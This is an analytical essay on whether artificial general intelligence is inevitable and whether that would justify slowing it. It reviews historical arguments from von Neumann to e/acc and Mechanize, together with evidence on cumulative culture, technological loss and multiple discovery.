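# Is AGI inevitable, and would that be a reason to stop or slow its development?

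## What the inevitability argument says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some definitions are looser. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) require only that it match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who build AI, and many who fear it, think AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Others think governments and developers can still choose how fast AI advances and in what direction. The disagreement has practical consequences because people cite inevitability to support policies ranging from halting AI research to speeding it up.

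The argument is older than the technology, and the people who first made it had to guess whether AGI was possible. As of December 2026, that takes much less guesswork. The strongest AI models work for long stretches on their own and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI arguably meets the loose definition of AGI above, but people still disagree about whether it meets the stricter one, partly because its ability remains uneven from task to task. Under either definition, the claim that AGI is impossible is now a weak reply to the inevitability argument.

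### The argument in steps

People rarely spell the argument out in full. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is possible.
2. People persistently try to improve their surroundings.
3. More intelligence helps with nearly every improvement that people want.
4. The technical prerequisites, such as faster chips and better training methods, accumulate over time.
5. Competition punishes refusal: a company or country that declines to build AGI loses ground to one that goes ahead.
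6. So people will build AGI sooner or later, provided civilisation and research continue.

According to the inevitability argument, somebody would want AGI because people want to improve things and intelligence is useful. Acting on that wish gets easier as the prerequisites accumulate. The argument relies on competition to explain why other people's reluctance would not prevent AGI.

"Inevitable" can mean two things here, and people often shift from one to the other. The eventual-arrival claim, which is the conclusion of the list, is that people will build AGI someday if civilisation and research continue. The fixed-path claim is that no one's choices can much change when AGI arrives or what form it takes.

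A toy calculation shows how the eventual-arrival claim can be true while the fixed-path claim is false. Suppose that in every year without AGI there is a 2% chance that somebody builds it. The chance of still having no AGI after *n* years is then 0.98^*n*, which is about 13% after a century and keeps falling towards zero. If strict international controls cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, the chance of having no AGI after *n* years becomes 0.998^*n*, which is about 82% after a century and also falls towards zero. AGI arrives eventually in both cases, but the median wait is about 34 years without the controls and about 346 years with them. (The numbers are invented, and 2% is surely too low for 2026, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.) The eventual-arrival claim does depend on the yearly chance not shrinking too fast. If controls kept tightening and it did, the total probability of AGI could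 stay well below 100% forever.

The fixed-path claim is a form of technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The eventual-arrival claim doesn't need determinism, since it can rest entirely on what people want and how they compete. The AI company Mechanize has defended something close to the fixed-path claim in an essay on the order of invention. Everyone who called in 2026 for slower AI development was counting on that claim being wrong.

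An argument from "AGI will come" to "we should stop or slow down" needs at least two more premises: that AGI would be worse if it came soon than if it came later, and that people are able to delay it. Anyone who accepts the fixed-path claim has to reject the second premise, which makes the advice to stop or slow down pointless. Someone who accepts only that AGI will eventually arrive can still ask whether extra time is worth having.

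Other people start from the same prediction and draw the opposite conclusion, that inevitability is a reason to hurry. Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete describes reasoning common inside AI companies that if they don't build AGI, someone else will, and less responsibly. The people who first developed the argument also disagreed about what it meant in practice.

### Von Neumann and Good

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early version of the argument in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine. His examples were nuclear energy, automation, communications and control of the climate, all of which he thought could be both useful and dangerous. He wanted to rule out, from the start, banning whichever technology looked worst.

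Von Neumann argued that the parts of technology and science are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would keep a dangerous part from developing. He also thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". Some harmful uses are military, so whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, but an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already solved its international problems. He put most weight on a cultural reason, which was that prohibition went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age". Not even the world wars, he thought, had disillusioned people enough to accept it. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only safety lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment".

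That is a strong case against permanent bans but a weaker one against delay. Von Neumann compared a ban with military secrecy, which he estimated works for perhaps half a decade. He granted that in the military case "even a few years' gain may be important". Someone who wants five more years to prepare for AGI could accept nearly everything in the essay.

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth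 century, but no one did.

Good opened by arguing for building the machine soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reads this as a response to the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that Good thought only better thinking could solve them. Barrat also notes that people who quote Good often omit his condition that people could stop inventing after this machine only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, so the 1965 sentence shouldn't be read as his settled view.

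### Vinge: a certain arrival and an open path

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the argument its modern form in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He saw four ways to get there: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might "wake up" together, interfaces might tie people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The number of routes was one reason for his confidence. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

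Before discussing whether anyone can avoid the Singularity, Vinge conceded that it might be impossible. He mentioned the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds, and he reported a 1992 workshop at which experts disagreed about the computing power of the brain. Most participants thought hardware would match it in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short. If the doubters were right, Vinge expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s and the Singularity never to happen. This was a fair test to set in advance, and hardware performance never levelled off in a way that stopped AI.

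He then claimed that the Singularity was inevitable if it was possible: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Advances in automation bring economic, military or even artistic advantages so compelling that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought the same competition would undermine safety measures. Any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous machine.

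"Someone else will get them first" is a good argument against one country giving up automation by itself. It is weaker in the case Vinge applied it to, where all governments are frightened at once, because it is much less clear who the someone else would be. It might be a company, a criminal group or a government that cheats. Their chances would depend on how much the project costs and how easily they could hide it, and Vinge discussed neither.

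Vinge then called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology", but immediately qualified this with "And yet: we are the initiators." He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", so that events unfold in ways less hostile to them than they otherwise might. He added that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge is. Vinge therefore accepted the eventual-arrival claim but rejected the fixed-path claim.

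His own proposal was intelligence amplification, his term for improving people with computers instead of building separate minds. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better tools for group work, and research on direct links to the brain. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer but ended up unsure. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because evolution has given humans a deadly attitude to competition.

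Vinge didn't resolve a tension in this position. If competition is strong enough to defeat every government on Earth, it's hard to see why it would leave anyone free to choose safer starting conditions, since the safer option will often be slower or weaker. His position works best where the safe choice also has a competitive advantage, or where people make it before the competition starts. Some of his proposals had such an advantage. He noted that work on portable interfaces was already attracting a lot of effort because of its economic benefits.

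According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge asserted in 1983 that the Singularity was inevitable but called the process that would bring it about unpredictable and "not important". He added competition and the claim about human nature in his 1993 paper.

### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) relied more heavily on a trend. He argued that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but then a new method takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he meant the law to cover both.

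His main evidence was the computing speed that a thousand dollars bought, across 49 machines. By his figures, that speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubled every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would see as much progress as about 200 centuries at the 2001 rate.

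Such a law still leaves people with decisions to make. The trend it describes is a record of what people paid for and worked on, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped. Kurzweil more or less admitted this when he said that "the economic imperative of a competitive marketplace" drives technology forward. His argument therefore depends on competition, as Vinge's does.

Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) replied to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who wanted researchers to abandon self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result" of a trend toward miniaturisation. He argued that relinquishing technological advancement would be "economic suicide", and that broad bans would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. Yet he also wrote that technology is "clearly not a single path", and he endorsed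 "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline under which nanotechnologists agree not to build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment.

Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and agreed with him that nobody can separate the benefits of technology from its risks. Von Neumann had made the same point with his image of lions and lambs. The three men drew different conclusions from it, so it evidently doesn't settle the policy by itself. Kaczynski concluded that people should renounce modern technology altogether, von Neumann that bans don't work, and Kurzweil that bans should be narrow.

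### Altman and effective accelerationism

By 2019 the argument had become a slogan. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "Technology happens because it is possible", consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist behind the atomic bomb. *Obsolete* quotes the remark as a Silicon Valley mantra and responds that technology is the product of deliberate human choices. Taken literally, Altman's sentence keeps only the premise about possibility, without a mechanism like the one Vinge offered.

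Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases its inevitability argument on physics. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's manifesto, which Obsolete quotes, includes the line "This engine cannot be stopped" and describes progress as a ratchet that nobody can turn back.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a companion text by Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), gives the reasoning. They start from a theory that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They argue that life does this, intelligent life does it better, and markets do it better still because they move resources towards whatever is useful to civilisation. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. The movement aims to follow "the will of the universe"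 by helping to speed up this process.

Even if the physics were right, a tendency of the universe would not imply that AGI will arrive by any particular date, let alone this century. The manifesto's policy position also undercuts its claim that the path is fixed. If nobody could affect the engine, it wouldn't need help, but *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* complains that over-regulation "slows down progress".

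### What the two sides disagree about

Fisher and Severini sort the people in this debate into "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Both camps have a strong and a weak version. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain. Vinge and Kurzweil belong to this group, and Fisher and Severini add Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Weak transformationalists think the change is likely. Fisher and Severini give the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example, because he made the change conditional on present technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible.

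Weak sceptics are willing to forecast but expect slower growth. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which flattens out, whereas Kurzweil thinks a chain of such curves adds up to an exponential. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range technological prediction isn't worth attempting.

According to Fisher and Severini, these positions differ on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will overcome its bottlenecks. They find that technical knowledge settles none of these questions and that people answer them according to how they think history works.

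Modis and Kurzweil share much of their data but disagree about when the curves level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and rising. The error shows how hard it is to predict where a curve will level off from partway up, though it doesn't prove Kurzweil right. Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for fitting curves. Bostrom drew on surveys of researchers. In one of them, only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer.

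Fisher and Severini's conclusion about possibility, though, has held up poorly. They wrote in January 2025 that the answers to all three questions were "not liable to scientific proof". Whether a machine truly understands anything may well remain a philosophical question, but people can test whether it can do the work, and the results since then have mostly gone against the sceptics.

The question about bottlenecks is more open, and it bears directly on the premise that prerequisites accumulate. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so researchers must keep increasing their effort to make the same progress. AI that does research might reverse this. Until it does, the speed of progress depends heavily on how much money and labour people choose to spend, which counts against the fixed-path claim. It counts less against the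 eventual-arrival claim, which requires only that progress doesn't stop short of AGI, however slow it is.

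## Whether a human drive to improve surroundings leads to AGI

The inevitability argument relies on the premise that people persistently try to improve their surroundings. Few people would deny this premise when it is loosely stated, but in that form it explains very little. People have always wanted better lives, and for nearly all of history that wish produced nothing like a computer. Anyone who predicts AGI from human nature needs to explain how the wish leads to increasingly capable technology, and why it should lead to AGI in particular.

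### The premise in philosophy and biology

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset made an unusually strong case for the premise in lectures he gave in 1933. He defined technology as the reform that people impose on nature to satisfy their needs. He thought that animals adapt to their environment, whereas people adapt the environment to themselves. For example, a cold animal that can't find somewhere warmer has to endure the cold or die, but a person can light a fire. He also counted seemingly superfluous things as needs, because people want to live well and not merely survive. If he was right, demand for technology has no obvious upper limit.

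Biologists would correct him about animals. Many organisms alter their own environment, which biologists call niche construction. Beavers dam streams, for example, and earthworms change the soil they live in. Later generations inherit the altered surroundings along with their genes. This supports the premise by showing that altering one's surroundings is much older than industrial society and isn't peculiar to one culture. But niche construction isn't always an improvement, since organisms can also exhaust or foul their habitats. And beavers have built dams for millions of years without going on to build computers, so computers must have come from something that people have and beavers lack.

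### How small improvements accumulate

The usual candidate is cumulative culture, the build-up of skills and tools over generations beyond what one person could invent. A learner watches somebody make a bow and tries to copy it, but the copy comes out slightly different, by mistake or because the learner tried something. Later learners copy only the bows that shoot well, so only the good changes last. After enough rounds of copying, people can have a bow that none of them could have designed from scratch.

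*Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Millen, 2008) reproduced this in a laboratory, using ten chains of ten people for each of two tasks. In one task, each person built a plane from a sheet of paper, aiming to make it fly as far as possible. In the other, each person built the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Participants watched the people before them for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. They could also inspect all the earlier planes or towers, with their scores.

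The first planes flew 226.5 cm on average and the tenth flew 714.6 cm. Average tower height rose from 33.5 cm to 53.3 cm. The evidence for the towers is weaker because the difference between the first and tenth was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, although there was a clear upward trend across all ten positions in a separate test.

*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* raises the objection that most people have made paper planes before. That is a fair criticism of the task, but the first person in each chain presumably had as much practice as the tenth, so earlier practice can't easily explain the improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), another paper-plane experiment, raises a more difficult problem. Planes improved along chains in which each person learned from one predecessor, but they improved about as much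 when individuals kept trying by themselves. Some of what looks like accumulated culture may therefore be ordinary trial and error.

People can also improve things they don't understand. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), a review of such experiments, they only need to selectively copy solutions that work. In one experiment in Lille, 14 chains of five French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could slide in or out. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their scores. The average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, and the physical maximum was about 154.

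The students' understanding didn't improve. The researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would win. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, when guessing would give 5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, and their wheels improved at a similar rate. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both relevant variables. Those who inherited a correct theory about one variable became worse at judging the effect of the other.

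This is relevant to AGI because people sometimes doubt that anyone can build intelligence without first understanding it. AI developers work partly as the students did, keeping training methods that score well before anyone can fully explain why they work. However, the wheel is a very simple case, and *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) objects that educated students at a screen, who already know some physics, do not represent prehistoric toolmakers well. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* also cites another study with the same set-up in which understanding did speed up improvement.

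Group size may also matter. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew these tools in a computer game over 15 rounds. According to Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020), tools in larger groups were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and these groups were more likely to keep a variety of tools.

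Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that the reanalysis gave a correct estimate only if group members behaved independently of one another. They estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80% chance of ending up with only the arrowhead, the easier tool. At that rate, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* makes the net is 0.8^*n*, which is 64% for a pair and about 3% for a group of 16. The observed results were consistent with this kind of calculation. Individuals in bigger groups were somewhat more likely to make the net, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that large groups keep difficult skills mostly because they contain more people who might have them, not because being in a large group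 makes people cleverer.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. They told people to make the plane fly further or the wheel roll faster, gave them a score, and in Lille paid them for speed. The results are decent evidence about how improvements accumulate once everyone agrees on what counts as better, but they are not evidence that people have a standing drive to improve things, or about what people would improve if left to themselves. AI research is similar in that developers also compete on tests with numerical scores, but somebody had to decide that those scores were worth improving.

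Refinement also has limits. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* uses the example of chimpanzees that make crude spears by biting branches. Better biting would produce sharper spears for a while, but biting crushes the fibres and makes them damp, so a bitten spear can only get so sharp. Going further requires exploiting a natural phenomenon that people weren't using before. Refinement alone would never have turned an abacus into a computer. If current AI training methods have a similar ceiling, developers had not hit it by late 2026, but a general wish for improvement doesn't guarantee that they won't.

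### When skills disappear

Tasmania is the best-known case of a society apparently losing technology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, notes that rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit contained about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape archaeological site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were fifteen. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

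Henrich blamed the smaller number of people who could learn from each other. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Copying is hard, so they typically fall short by an amount *α*. Their results also scatter, by an amount *β*, so a lucky or inventive learner may beat the original. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. Average skill changes in each generation by

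Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

This is positive only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). To avoid losing the skill, a population needs about 83 learners if *α* is five times *β*, and about 616 if *α* is seven times *β*. A modestly harder skill can therefore require a much bigger population, and a shrinking population should lose its hardest skills and keep its easy ones.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that this isn't what happened. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. This is a serious problem for Henrich's model, which predicts that harder skills are lost first.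 Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents and don't all seek out the best craftsman. In their simulations, population size has no effect if children learn only from a parent.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared fishing equipment across ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact and found simpler equipment where populations were small. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a baited bamboo crab trap with 16 working parts counted as 16. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar relationship across 40 farming and herding groups.

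Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for tool complexity, and only two supported population size. In four of the others, tool complexity correlated only with measures of environmental risk. People seem to have made more elaborate tools where a failed hunt or harvest would have been more dangerous. The debate has continued, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) mentions the suggestion that population size may matter more among farmers than among hunter-gatherers.

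The dispute over Tasmania matters little for AGI. Billions of people now share written records and computer code, so AI researchers are unlikely to forget how to train a model short of something close to a collapse of civilisation, which the eventual-arrival claim already excludes. The differences between these societies are more informative, because their toolkits varied greatly even though their people were presumably equally keen to live well. If the drive is the same everywhere, it can't explain those differences. Risk, contact with other groups and population size may help explain them.

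### Organised resistance and Cardwell's law

People also stop improvements on purpose. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, draw on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who points out that a new technique causes losses for people whose equipment or skills are tied to the old one. They have good reason to resist, and because they would lose in the market, they have to do so outside it, usually through government. Governments can restrict imports, grant monopolies or set safety standards that the new technique can't meet. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Comin and Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

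Mokyr uses this to explain Cardwell's law, which the historian Donald Cardwell put forward in 1972: "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period." As a country gets rich from one set of techniques, more of its powerful people stand to lose from the next set, and they eventually gain enough influence over policy to slow things down. "Law" overstates a pattern seen in a limited number of countries, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that human nature guarantees steady progress, because people in the same country share that nature and evidently want incompatible things.

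However, Cardwell added that whenever a leading nation had flagged, another had so far taken over. Resistance within a country has often worked, but invention has continued in the world as a whole. Mokyr thinks rivalry between states is a large part of the reason. If so, Cardwell's law gives little reason to hope that vested interests will prevent AGI, unless they win in every country capable of building it. It also gives little support to the idea that a human drive alone keeps technology advancing, because in Mokyr's account, overcoming resistance at home takes pressure from abroad.

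### From wanting improvement to wanting AGI

Even if people always pursue some improvement, it doesn't follow that they will eventually pursue a particular one, such as AGI. Similarly, the fact that somebody is always reading a novel doesn't mean that every novel will be read.

Ortega thought that people have to decide what sort of life they want before they can know which techniques they need. In his example, a Buddhist ascetic who wants to be free of desire will work on techniques of meditation, while an English gentleman who wants comfort and command over the material world will work on machines, though both are trying to improve their lives. Ortega's definition of technology therefore supports the claim that people will keep inventing, but he would have had no reason to infer from it that they must invent AGI.

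Narrower AI tools, such as a program that reads X-rays or one that predicts the shapes of proteins, could provide much of what people hope to get from AGI. If those tools met most needs, there would be less demand for a general system. This argument is weaker than it was ten years ago, because developers have found that training one large model and adapting it to many jobs is often cheaper than building a separate system for each, and that general models are better at many of those jobs. The search for useful tools has so far led towards generality, which supports the inevitability argument but doesn't settle how far developers will go. Some customers may want a system that can answer questions on any subject but not one that acts unsupervised for weeks, although plenty will want both.

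The same drive can also be a reason not to build AGI. Residents who block a polluting factory are trying to improve their surroundings as much as its owner is. Someone who campaigns against AGI because they expect it to make life worse is acting on the same drive. Restraint therefore doesn't necessarily go against human nature, though people often suggest it does. Whether people build AGI or oppose it depends on what they expect it to bring, and those expectations can change with evidence, argument or a bad accident.

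None of this guarantees that people will hold back from building AGI, because they disagree about whether it would make life better, and those who expect it to are the most likely to work on it. A company that builds AGI could also earn enormous profits while everyone else bears most of the risk, so its owners might improve their own surroundings and worsen other people's.

### Whether some group will always want it

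A defender of inevitability can reply that intelligence, unlike a factory or a crab trap, helps with almost any goal. A government wants it for defence, a drug company for research, and a charity for fighting poverty. The defender only has to show that one capable group wants AGI, not that humanity as a whole does, and with so many reasons to want it, some group always will.

This reply is convincing about whether anyone will want to build AGI. As of December 2026, several companies have openly made AGI their goal, so the reply doesn't need a theory of human nature to support it. How far it holds in the future depends on how many groups can build AGI. Suppose each capable group later has only a 1% chance of wanting to, independently of the others. With 1,000 groups, the chance that none of them wants to is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With five groups, it is about 95%. The groups wouldn't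 actually be independent, since a frightening accident or a new treaty could change all their minds at once.

A group may also want AGI but hold back from building it because the project is expensive or because the group fears the result. To conclude that somebody will build it, the defender must show that groups compete, so that those that would prefer to wait expect to lose by waiting. Vinge treated competitiveness as part of human nature, but a person can strongly want to live better and have little wish to beat a rival, and only the wish to beat a rival gives anyone a reason to race.

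The reply also holds only if there is no effective prohibition. A prohibition could work even if people still wanted AGI. Nearly everyone would like more money, yet few people print their own, because the equipment is hard to get and the penalties are severe. A ban on AGI could work similarly if governments could reliably identify the groups with enough computing power and stop them. The comparison is imperfect because an economy can absorb some successful counterfeiting, whereas a single successful AGI project would defeat the ban.

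The human drive to improve things matters most over long periods. If governments banned AGI, the people who remembered why would eventually die, and their successors would still have diseases to cure and enemies to worry about. That drive is a good reason to expect that some of them would want to try again, but it doesn't indicate whether they would succeed. A permanent ban would need continual enforcement, because demand for AGI would probably keep coming back.

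## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order whoever makes them

Demand alone doesn't produce a technology, so defenders of inevitability also claim that each invention becomes possible once certain others exist, and that somebody makes it soon afterwards. If so, it hardly matters which inventor, company or government acts, because another would have done the same at about the same time.

### The technology tree

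Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue the strongest form of the claim that inventions arrive in a fixed order whoever makes them. They founded the company Mechanize to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. This is a reason to check their examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

They picture technology as a tree of dependencies. The telescope required knowing how to grind lenses, and electric lighting required a way to generate electricity. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now.

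Much of the evidence offered for a fixed order consists of inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the electrolytic process still used to make the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of a coming patent application, for a nearly identical design. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

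These cases are real, but the inventors were less separate than they look. Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, yet they had learned much the same chemistry, and both were working soon after electric generators made industrial electrolysis practical. Their coincidence suggests that people within one connected scientific culture can reach the same idea independently when the conditions are right, but it doesn't show that a culture with a different history would have reached it too.

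Barnett and colleagues use the example of the Aztecs and the Spanish, who met in 1519 after more than 10,000 years of separation. Both had irrigated farms, street grids, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. Both also used zero, but Europeans had taken it from India by way of Arabic mathematics, so Spain is a poor example of the independent invention of zero.

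How similar the two societies look depends on how broadly one describes them. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this, because people can push a wheelbarrow and because the Incas had llamas, which they loaded but did not harness. Either way, the order differed. Mesoamericans built large cities without wheeled transport, which Europeans had used for thousands of years, and they had no ocean-going fleets or guns. Most large societies may arrive at farming, cities and bureaucracy, but there is little evidence for a fixed sequence beyond that.

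The example closest to AGI is GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that the world first had enough computing power to train such a model around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022, only about two years later. But Nvidia's revenue, like Kurzweil's trend in computing speed, reflects what people chose to pay for. If they had bought half as many chips, the necessary computing power would have arrived later, and OpenAI might still have needed only two years to use it. The example is decent evidence that developers quickly use a prerequisite once they have it, but it doesn't show that the prerequisite had to come when it did.

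Other gaps have been much longer. Drago mentions an astronomical computer that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC and that nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it far less useful there than in Europe. In both cases the technology was possible, but people did little with it for a long time.

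Barnett and colleagues also concede more than their title suggests. They say that bans and other barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and they want to hasten full automation, so they must think people can affect when it arrives. They are defending the view that the order of inventions and the eventual outcome are fixed, which someone who wants to slow AGI down can accept.

### What lists of multiple discoveries can show

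The argument that inventions are inevitable because several people make them independently is at least two centuries old. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such inventions, 148 by the count in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. According to the technology writer Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

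The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, when he argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one scientist would make them independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that discoveries made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation". He noted that other scientists later repeated many discoveries that Henry Cavendish had made and left unpublished. Merton still thought genius mattered, because one great scientist could do the work of a considerable number of lesser ones and so make discoveries happen sooner.

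Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and when an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. People often leave out the second condition, as Barnett and colleagues do when they quote Merton's 1961 claim. Attention depends on funding, fashion and law, so under Merton's theory a society has more influence over what it discovers than under theirs.

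There is also a statistical problem with reasoning from lists of multiples. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people reaching into a tree with a thousand apples. Some apples get several hands, some get one and some get none. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given finding, and on average *μ* of them would make it, then the probability that exactly *k* people make it is close to

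P(*k*) = *μ*^*k* e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, and it gives these shares:

| Average number of potential discoverers per finding | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Several people make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

Frequent multiples don't show that everything possible gets found. With an average of 1, about 42% of the findings that anybody made would be multiples, but more than a third of the possible findings would remain unmade, and no list of discoveries would include them. Even if half of all actual discoveries were multiples, the average would be only about 1.26, and people would miss 28% of what they could have found.

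The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas, and reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in them. He concluded that technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the pattern best and the spirit of the times came second. The role of luck counted against the lone-genius theory as much as against social determinism.

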